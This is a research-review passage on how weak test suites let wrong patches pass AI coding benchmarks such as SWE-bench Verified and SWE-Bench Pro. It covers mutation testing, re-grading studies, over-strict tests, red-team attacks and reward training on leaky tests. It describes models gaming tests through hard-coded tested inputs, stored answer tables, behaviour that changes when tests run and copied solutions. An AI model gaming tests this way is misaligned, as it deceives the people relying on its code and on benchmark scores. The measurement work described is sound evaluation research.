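Hamidi and colleagues conclude that standard mutants don't couple with faults made by language models, but they never measured coupling. They could have applied the check that Just and colleagues used for human bugs, or measured how far the tests that fail on a fault overlap with those that fail on a mutant. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, describe the usual measure, the Ochiai coefficient. If *B* is the set of tests that fail on the bug and *M* is the set that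 fail on the mutant, it is

|*M* ∩ *B*| / √(|*M*| × |*B*|).

The coefficient is 1 if the bug and the mutant make exactly the same tests fail, and 0 if they have no failing tests in common. Suppose a bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests are in both groups. The coefficient is then 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5.

Hamidi and colleagues showed that test suites killing as many mutants as their pools allow still miss most of the hard faults. This may be because the faults don't couple with the mutants, but there are other explanations. Human bugs chosen to be equally hard to expose might escape just as often, and the experiment included none for comparison. Hamidi and colleagues also don't name the mutation tool or list its operators, so it is unclear which mistakes the mutants could imitate.

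Mahmud compared language models' real mistakes with standard mutants more directly. For each of 42 hardware designs, the benchmark has a correct version, a version with a real mistake by a language model, and a version with a standard mutant. Twelve models reviewed each version separately. They missed 28 of 504 real mistakes (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more real mistakes than mutants. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change a single visible token, while a model's mistake sits in code generated to look right.

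The difference is clear, but it may not carry over to tests. A reviewer can notice a symbol that looks out of place, but a test only runs the code, so it catches a strange-looking mistake no more easily than a natural-looking one that produces the same output.

Studies differ on how closely bugs in AI-written code resemble those in human code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found a model's code shared common mistakes with human code, and another, by Tambon and colleagues, that found ten bug patterns that differ from human ones. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) made a large comparison across several programming languages and also reports systematic differences between human and AI defects.

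According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), the categories of mistakes that Tambon and colleagues identified in AI-written code include misinterpreted tasks, missing corner cases, invented objects and wrong attributes. Mutation operators could imitate some of these better than others. Deleting a condition produces a missing corner case, like the leap-year program without its 400-year rule. An invented object usually crashes the program, so almost any test that reaches it will fail. A misinterpreted task can affect the whole program, which no single-token change can reproduce. Humans make such mistakes too, and wrong algorithms accounted for many of the human bugs that Just and colleagues could not match with any operator.

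There is also indirect evidence that language models and people make different mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites built around models' errors miss human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. The gap could also arise if the human-written bugs were harder to detect.

Together, these results make it likely that AI mistakes differ somewhat from human ones. They don't establish that killing standard mutants is less useful against AI mistakes than against human ones. Showing that would take an experiment that runs the same test suites on human and AI bugs in the same programs, matched for difficulty.

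One way around the problem is to replace mutants with wrong programs written by language models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) did this to find a smaller set of tests that would be as effective as the full set in EvalPlus, which adds many tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The smaller set had to preserve branch coverage, kill the same mutants and reject the same wrong programs by existing models. The paper argues that these programs can stand in for those of a new model because different models may fail on the same tests. The method is less reliable if the new model makes different mistakes.

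### Mutants written by language models

Language models can also write the mutants. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), mutants from the best model had an average Ochiai coefficient of 0.60 with real Java bugs, compared with 0.36 for Major, a tool that uses fixed operators. Wang and colleagues gave models examples of past bugs from similar code and trained them on mutants known to be coupled with real bugs. This raised the average detection rate on 1,991 Java bugs to 93%, from 58% with an earlier method. The detection rate measures whether the tests that expose a bug also kill its mutants. Both studies compared the mutants with human bugs, so it remains unknown whether these mutants are any closer to AI mistakes.

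Kiele and colleagues instead gave models a correct program and asked them to add a subtle bug that its tests would miss. The programs came from HumanEval and MBPP, whose original suites have about eight and three tests per task, respectively. An attempt counted as successful if the altered program passed the original tests but failed at least one of the many tests that EvalPlus added. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the experiment, with mutmut, a standard mutation tool for Python.

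| Source of the wrong program | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 87.8% | 79.1% |

The figures for mutmut include many mutants that didn't run properly. Without those, its rates are about 7% and 10%, still below the model's rates when the tests were hidden. The original HumanEval tests killed 83% of the mutants that ran, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro got a wrong program past the same tests in at least 88% of tasks when it could read them. GPT-4.1 Mini did so in only 32% of tasks, so the result depends heavily on the attacking model.

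The bugs the model wrote when it could see the tests were not especially subtle. A typical one failed 10% to 30% of the added tests, much like the bugs written without seeing the tests. The model gained its advantage by placing ordinary bugs where the original tests didn't check for them. Some bugs also escaped the added tests. Of 65 programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed both sets of tests, one of the researchers judged 49 to contain real bugs.

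Hiding the tests helped much less when the model could try again. In a further experiment, Kiele and colleagues allowed up to two more attempts and, after a failed test, showed the model the input and expected output. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%, even though it never saw the full set of tests.

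## Coding benchmarks re-graded with stronger tests

Kiele and colleagues worked with short exercises with only a handful of tests each. Benchmarks built from real projects have larger suites, and many of the patches agents have submitted to them are public. Researchers can write stronger tests, run them on patches the benchmark has already accepted, and count how many of those patches fail.

The developer who wrote the tests for a SWE-bench task wanted to show that a particular fix worked. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, such tests validate one specific change and don't set a standard independent of the implementation. They can accept a wrong fix because they cover only the inputs the developer had in mind. They can also reject a correct fix because they depend on a detail of the original one, such as the name of a new function.

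### Early re-grading

EvalPlus, published in 2023, used a language model to write new test inputs for the exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, then altered those inputs automatically to produce many more. It took the expected results from the reference solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus added 80 times as many tests, and *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15% to 20% as a result.

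In 2024, SWE-bench+ manually reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), some patches passed because the issue text already contained the solution, and others because the tests were too weak. Better tests would address only the second problem.

In 2025, UTBoost used a language model to write extra unit tests for SWE-bench and found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. But when Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on 11,041 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, only 105 failed, across 10 of the 500 tasks.

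SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing test files on the accepted patches of three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behavior between an accepted patch and the reference patch. It traces how the existing tests reach the patched code, gives a language model both patches and the code on that path, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. This produced such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

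A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One of these stopped a spurious error about imaginary coordinates by switching off the check in the affected mode, which also let through points with genuinely imaginary coordinates. They estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, but it is the share that behave differently. A hackability rate also counts differences from the reference patch, so it too may include patches that are correct.

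METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review by project maintainers of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers may reject a patch for reasons that tests don't cover, such as untidy code, so the share they would not merge isn't a rate of false acceptance.

### SWE-ABS

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make Django, a web framework, pass the database password in an environment variable when it starts PostgreSQL's command-line client. Python requires environment variables to be text, so the reference patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The pull request's test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 accepted patches that omit the conversion and fail when a test uses a number as the password.

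A mutant that deletes `str()` from the reference patch would have exposed this gap. It is less clear that all 25 patches should fail. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request for the environment variable, with no mention of numeric passwords, and a developer could reasonably assume that a password is text.

SWE-ABS strengthens a test suite in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests for corner cases. It then loosens any new tests that check for details specific to the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the lines the patch affects. Starting from the changed lines, it traces each variable forwards to the code that uses it and backwards to the code that sets it, staying within the same function or class. If the new tests miss any of those lines, GPT-5 writes more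 tests to run them.

In the second stage, the model writes up to two mutant patches per task. Each must be wrong in a way that relates to the issue, yet still pass the pull request's tests. Three models then vote on whether the mutant patch is relevant and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. If a wrong patch passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails one of those tests, GPT-5 loosens that test. In a sample of 100 mutant patches, the models' verdicts on equivalence matched a human's 98% of the time.

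In one task, a file reader should recognise the marker `NO` in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant patch recognised only `NO` and `no`, and survived because the tests used only those two spellings. An agent that special-cases the tested inputs would write much the same code.

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked submissions. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. In a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the method rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97.

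The 19.78% is the share of accepted patches that the new tests rejected, whereas a false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that were accepted. Thirty submissions, each covering 500 tasks, make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all the failed attempts were wrong and the new tests are right, the original suites accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or about 36%.

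Yu and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes:

| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set of tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet covered | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests based on mutant patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect comes from asking a capable model for more tests. Covering the remaining lines adds little, while the mutant patches add 53 tasks. This is good evidence that surviving mutants reveal gaps that coverage misses, although the comparison doesn't hold the number of tests constant. The result doesn't show that a mutation score would have identified the weak suites in advance, because two mutants per task are too few for a meaningful score.

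Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand to check for false rejections. In 53 tasks (10.6%), the tests enforced details of the reference patch even after the automatic loosening. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in pytest when it displayed binary data. The reference patch happened to cut the displayed value to 42 characters, and the new tests required at most 42 characters, although the issue hadn't asked for this limit.

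Yu and colleagues corrected the over-strict tests in 53 tasks by hand before calculating the main results. Leaving those tasks out gives 206 strengthened tasks and 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The 10.6% they call a false-negative rate is the share of tasks with an over-strict test, not the share of correct patches that fail. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that were incomplete. They had no category for correct patches, so this sample doesn't show how often correct patches fail either.

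### Fixed operators and model-written variants

Li and colleagues also created wrong variants of the reference patch, but they used both standard mutation operators and a language model, which allows the two methods to be compared on the same tasks. They took 32 operators from existing Python tools and tried each ten times at random places in the code around the patch. GPT-5-mini read the tests and wrote ten variants per task. Li and colleagues then filtered out variants that seemed equivalent to the reference patch and counted how many of the rest passed the original test suite.

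| Source of the variants | Surviving variants | Tasks with at least one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 32 fixed operators | 209 | 50 (10%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,915 | 380 (76%) |
| Both | 2,124 | 385 (77%) |

The fixed operators left no surviving mutant in 450 tasks, but GPT-5-mini found one in 335 of those (74%). It also found one in 45 of the 50 tasks (90%) where an operator's mutant did survive. Surviving standard mutants therefore indicate a weaker suite, but their absence is little evidence that a model that can read the tests won't find a gap.

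Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write tests to reject the survivors. They kept only those that passed on the reference patch, failed on at least one survivor, and passed on rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave identically, for example with renamed variables or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. A language model then screened out tests tied to one implementation. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The other 174 tasks with a survivor got no usable test, either because the survivor was acceptable or because GPT-5-mini failed to write one.

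The new tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. With SWE-ABS, the top ten lost 10.8 to 17.2 percentage points. The smaller drop could mean that Li and colleagues' tests reject fewer correct patches or that they miss more wrong ones. Their rewriting check can't show which explanation is right, because it preserves everything the reference patch outputs. For example, a test that requires the exact wording of an error message passes the check, and only the screening model can remove it.

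Li and colleagues also examined 77 tasks by hand to see why variants survived:

- In 56%, the tests tried too few inputs. One checked a single security setting for database connections and ignored the others.
- In 19%, the tests skipped some of the paths that the patch changed.
- In 17%, the assertions were too weak. One test converted pages of results to lists and compared their contents, so it couldn't tell whether the code had returned proper page objects.
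- In 8%, the tests lacked some condition in the environment.

An assertion-type profile addresses only the third group, and it would probably classify the comparison of page contents as strong. A generic edge-case list of nulls, zeros and empty values doesn't include the other security settings, so edge-case coverage suits the first group less well than it seems to.

### Tests that reject correct patches

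All of these studies run additional tests on patches that had already passed, so the re-grading can only lower an agent's score. To find tests that are too strict, researchers have to examine the patches that failed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforce implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems, bringing the total to the 59.4% reported earlier. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among the 362 left out of the audit.

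In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before any assertion runs. In another, the pull request fixed three issues and its tests check all three, but the agent receives the description of only one.

Over-strict tests aren't necessarily hard to game. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows it recalled the name from Django's later releases. A test like this favours agents that have seen the reference patch or its documentation over agents that can only solve the task as described.

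OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, found similar problems. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of all public tasks). A separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The earlier estimate of about 30% comes from these two reviews. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about its author's independent audit, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

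The engineers chose "low-coverage tests" as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Yet SWE-ABS found a wrongly accepted patch in 65% of the tasks it sampled from the same benchmark. The sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, and some of the new tests may be too strict, but the gap is large. People who read a test suite probably overlook many omissions that become obvious once somebody writes a wrong patch that passes.

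In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured over-strictness on a larger scale. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, but not the reference patch, and judged whether a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. On tasks whose test suites were already known to be over-strict or sound, both models flagged 89% of the over-strict suites and only 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

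Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. Each loosened suite still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on both the reference patch and patches that had passed before. From the top 30 submissions, they re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix itself, and 61% now passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They had the model loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct. One loosened test accepted any absolute path that names the program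 pylint, including the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`. Mutation testing could have caught this, since a loosened suite should still kill mutants that break behaviour the issue asks for.

### Why both error rates matter

A suite can raise its mutation score by becoming too strict. Suppose an issue reports that the earlier `shipping` function accepts negative totals and asks for a `ValueError` instead. The reference patch adds two lines:

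```
if total < 0:
    raise ValueError("total is negative")
```

One mutant reverses the comparison, another changes "less than" to "at most", and a third alters the message. One agent submits a correct patch with a differently worded message. Another agent's patch also has its own wording, but it wrongly refuses an order with a total of 0. The table shows the results of running four test suites on the mutants and the two patches.

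| Suite | Mutants killed | Correct patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of −5 must raise `ValueError` | 1 of 3 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Same, plus the exact message | 2 of 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Same as the first, plus a total of 0 must cost 5 | 2 of 3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| All of these tests | 3 of 3 | Rejected | Rejected |

The suite with the perfect mutation score rejects every patch whose author didn't guess the message. The two suites that each kill two mutants have the same mutation score and both reject the wrong patch, but only the one that tests a total of 0 accepts the correct patch.

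Let *p* again be the share of attempts that are correct and *a* the share of wrong attempts that pass, and let *b* be the share of correct attempts that fail. The benchmark then reports a score of

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If 70% of an agent's patches are correct, a suite that accepts 20% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones will report a score of 69%. This is only one percentage point too low, even though the suite grades 13% of the patches wrongly, because the two types of error nearly cancel out. Fixing only one type would make the score less accurate.

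False rejections also raise the share of wrong code among the patches that pass, which becomes

(1 − *p*)*a* / ((1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *b*)).

In the earlier example of a hard task, 71% of the passing code was wrong. If the suite also rejects half of the correct attempts, that share rises to 83%. In training, an over-strict suite removes good examples, so the model learns from a larger proportion of bad ones.

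Both errors are large on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 points. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, the median submission in their top 30 would gain 45 tasks, or 9 points. Each study re-graded only the patches that could move the score in one direction, so neither result is a corrected score.

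Carefully repairing a test suite can reduce both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, graded the same patches before and after its developers repaired the tests. One original suite required the program to convert a piece of text to a particular internal format, and it rejected three patches that the repaired version accepts. Another suite checked only some of the failure types that the task covers. The repaired version checks more of them and rejects an incomplete patch that had passed.

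### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Their version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, keeps 642 tasks, 391 of them with task-specific repairs. In the last round of audits, AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag.

Nearly all the revisions changed the instructions and left the tests alone. The instructions now have to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac, and a test expected the name `Sample` where agents reasonably returned `Sample.app`. Once the instruction said to remove the suffix, all five systems tested on it solved the task. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then implemented each revised instruction, and the revision went into the benchmark only if that code passed. This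 is a strong check against rejecting correct solutions, but an instruction that spells out an exact value or string also reveals to the agent what the hidden tests check.

The engineers wrote no new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and repaired one by adding an assertion. In one discarded task, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

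Other changes make tampering harder. Agents can no longer reach the internet, and the grader applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project, so the agent's other alterations don't affect the result. In the old set-up, an agent could have passed by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED".

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, which is good evidence that few tests still reject correct patches but doesn't show how many accept wrong ones. As a final check, Dan and colleagues confirmed that every reference patch passes and every empty patch fails, but this again tests only two programs per task. They removed under 5% of the original tasks for insufficient tests, whereas SWE-ABS had caught a wrongly accepted patch in 65%. Many weak suites probably remain, and researchers have since attacked the repaired benchmark directly.

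The older versions are now much less trusted. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after its second audit. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

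*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that AI companies still publish their scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about memorisation. It also points out that OpenAI never released its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't check whether a low mutation score, or any other metric, would have identified the tasks that the engineers found too weak.

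## Attacks on test suites and the rate of wrong patches accepted

In an attack on a test suite, a researcher asks a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Attacks can find gaps that re-grading old submissions misses, because re-grading reveals a gap only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes because of it. Attacks therefore give the most direct evidence of how hard a suite is to game, but the result also depends on the attacker and on how the researcher decides that a passing patch is wrong.

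### How Rajan measured the hackability rate

The hackability rate is the share of tasks that are hackable, meaning that the attacker finds at least one patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch. Rajan measured it on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four steps:

1. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, with an instruction not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each.
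2. The benchmark's own grader ran the patches that the model had rated at least 7 out of 10.
3. A program compared the text of each passing patch with the reference patch and discarded copies, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.
4. For each remaining task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 probe inputs. The script ran twice with the reference patch, to exclude inputs whose results vary from run to run, and once with each passing patch. If any of the remaining results differed, the task counted as hackable.

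The grader ran 127 patches, and 25 of them passed, covering 14 tasks. Five of the 25 were copies of the reference patch, and two more matched it on every probe. The other 18 behaved differently and covered 11 tasks, so the hackability rate was 22.4%. Without the comparison to the reference patch, the rate would have been 28.6%, because it would have included three tasks where the attacker passed the tests only by submitting the correct fix.

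14% of the attempts produced a patch that passed the tests but differed from the reference. The rate per task is higher because a single success makes a task hackable, so it can only rise with more attempts.

Rajan also read the 18 patches and classed 11 as genuine hacks and 7 as borderline. Seven of the 11 hacks rely on a particular name or value that appears in the tests, so they are small versions of the program that stores the answers. One changes its behaviour when a test is running. The other three are general but wrong, for example because they skip a necessary comparison.

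### The same tests under different attackers

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the excerpt from the reference patch. The rates for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

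The tests are the same in every row, so the attacker accounts for all of the variation. The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt gave 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but not always the same ones, and 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one run. A hackability rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attacker's name, the information it had and the number of attempts, and a rate of zero would show only that one attacker had failed.

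Hiding the reference patch lowers the rate partly because the attacker then sometimes writes the correct fix by accident. When the reference was hidden, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches (31%) matched it, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see the reference and avoid it. If a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

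An agent in training doesn't see the reference patch, so 32.0% is a more relevant figure for it than 57.8%. But in all three settings the attacker could read the tests that check the fix, which SWE-bench normally hides from agents. The sample is also narrow, consisting of the first 50 tasks in the dataset, minus one whose reference patch failed, all from Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

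Agents do better on hackable tasks than on others, as expected if weak tests inflate benchmark scores, but most of the gap reflects which tasks are easy to pass rather than which have weak tests. Across 134 public submissions, agents solved the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people rated as similarly difficult. However, a task counts as hackable only if the attacker gets some patch to pass, and that is easier on tasks that are easy to solve. When Rajan used all 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed in any way, including with the correct fix, the gap was nearly the same, at 27.1 points. Pooling the three runs left a modest extra effect for hackable tasks (*p* = 0.014).

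### When a difference is not an error

Some of the differences that make a task count as hackable are harmless. One Django issue asks for a particular result when a list of fields is empty. The reference patch gives that result for any empty collection, while one passing patch gives it only for an empty list. Both patches do what the issue asked.

The last column of the table uses a stricter rule, which counts a difference only if it occurs on an input given in the issue. That rule lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 8.2%. With the same tests and patches, counting only the tasks with a patch that Rajan classed as a genuine hack gives a rate of 16.3%.

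The stricter rule can also miss real hacks. If the issue and the test use the same example, a patch that special-cases it gives the right answer on the input that the rule checks. Each task also has only 6 to 12 probe inputs, chosen by a model, so any rule will miss some differences.

### Attacks on newer benchmarks

Rajan required stronger proof for benchmarks released in 2026, counting a passing attack only if it also failed an additional test that the reference solution passes. Sonnet 5.5 generally made one attempt per task without seeing the tests and another after reading them.

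| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

Dan and colleagues rewrote many instructions but almost no tests for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version. At least 23 of its tasks are hackable, and another 35 had a passing patch that the probes could not show to be either right or wrong. The accepted patches included stored tables of tested inputs and checks that reject only the inputs in the tests.

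DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch instead of tests taken from pull requests, and the two Terminal-Bench sets consist of command-line tasks for agents. The lower rates on all three fit the view that tests written to judge any solution are harder to game than tests written to check one particular fix. The tasks also differ, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

### Wrong patches that agents submitted

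An attack shows what a suite would accept, but not how often agents submit such code. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each submission, an AI agent split the task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the submission might violate, and wrote tests for them. Each test had to fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution. Another agent compared the test with the task description and discarded it if it checked for something the description didn't require.

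This procedure refuted 1,545 submissions (34.4%). The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The high figure for DeepSWE is surprising, since its tests had held up well against attack.

Rajan also audited DeepSWE submissions, with a very different result. The audit confirmed only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models as wrong. Yet the two audits found differences in behaviour about equally often. In Rajan's data, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions required. Two models reviewed these differences separately and agreed that 47 were errors. In a stricter review, a model confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

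The audits covered different models and submissions, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the similar rates of 40% and 43.5% suggest that the audits differ less in their findings about what the code does than in what they count as an error. Yao and colleagues checked whether each test was a fair reading of the task, and considered a submission refuted if it failed one fair test. Rajan's reviewers had to agree that the patch itself was wrong, and the paper describes its count as a lower bound. Models made the judgements in both audits.

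A reduced version of *TestJack* audits only a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks it refuted 1,863 of 2,931 passing submissions, but the full audit had accepted about half of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which leave it unclear whether a tested behaviour is required.

### Wrong fixes in training data

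Rajan audited a subset of the 5,016 passing runs used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, taking one run per task from 12 projects and excluding patches identical to the reference. The audit reached a result for 873 patches.

Of these 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one probe, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873). It judged 91 harmless, for example because only the order of the results differed, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

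Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing those verdicts. It labelled 56 of the 60 wrong fixes as wrong, along with 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must label a fix wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled any of these cases.

Two other training sets had lower rates. Of the patches checked, 5.4% were wrong fixes in the data from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, and 2.3% were in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the review was stricter. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA data were incomplete or broke something else. For the other two, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that didn't address the issue could still earn the reward.

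These percentages estimate the share of passing attempts that are wrong, the quantity that the earlier selection formula gives. They are far below the 57.8% of tasks that a determined attacker can hack, because most of the agents in these runs were presumably trying to solve the issue.

### Training on a leaky reward

Whether a few per cent of wrong fixes harm the model that learns from them is a separate question. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a controlled experiment and registered the main analysis before collecting data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, by reinforcement learning on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. The reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise, in one condition and from the roughly 105 extra tests per exercise that EvalPlus provides in the other. The conditions were otherwise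 the same, and each had five runs with different random seeds.

Zhang then tested both sets of models on 292 new exercises, using only the extra tests. The models trained with the stronger reward were ahead by 0.20 percentage points, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. During training, the weak tests had given 8.37 points more reward. They thus inflated scores on the training exercises, with almost no measurable loss of ability on new ones.

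Part of the explanation is how this kind of training assigns credit. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same exercise and reinforces those with above-average reward. If two attempts are correct and a third is wrong but passes, all three get the same credit, so the wrong program isn't favoured over the correct ones. When every passing attempt in the group is wrong, the algorithm reinforces only wrong code. Judging by the extra tests, that happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

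The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. Almost half of these attempts contained real errors, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Results were similar for two other small models, whose share of falsely rewarded attempts didn't grow even over 800 steps, although one of those two results had little statistical power.

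The experiment is reassuring only within narrow limits. Training improved scores on new exercises by 1.6 to 2.9 points in either condition, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the benefit. The models were also making ordinary mistakes on short exercises, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed wider misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat, whereas these models had not.

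Zhang also tested whether one can predict on which exercises wrong code will be rewarded. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each exercise. Zhang took the solutions that passed the original tests and measured what share of them failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of falsely rewarded attempts during training. Some of that correlation is expected, because both shares come from the same model and the same two sets of tests.

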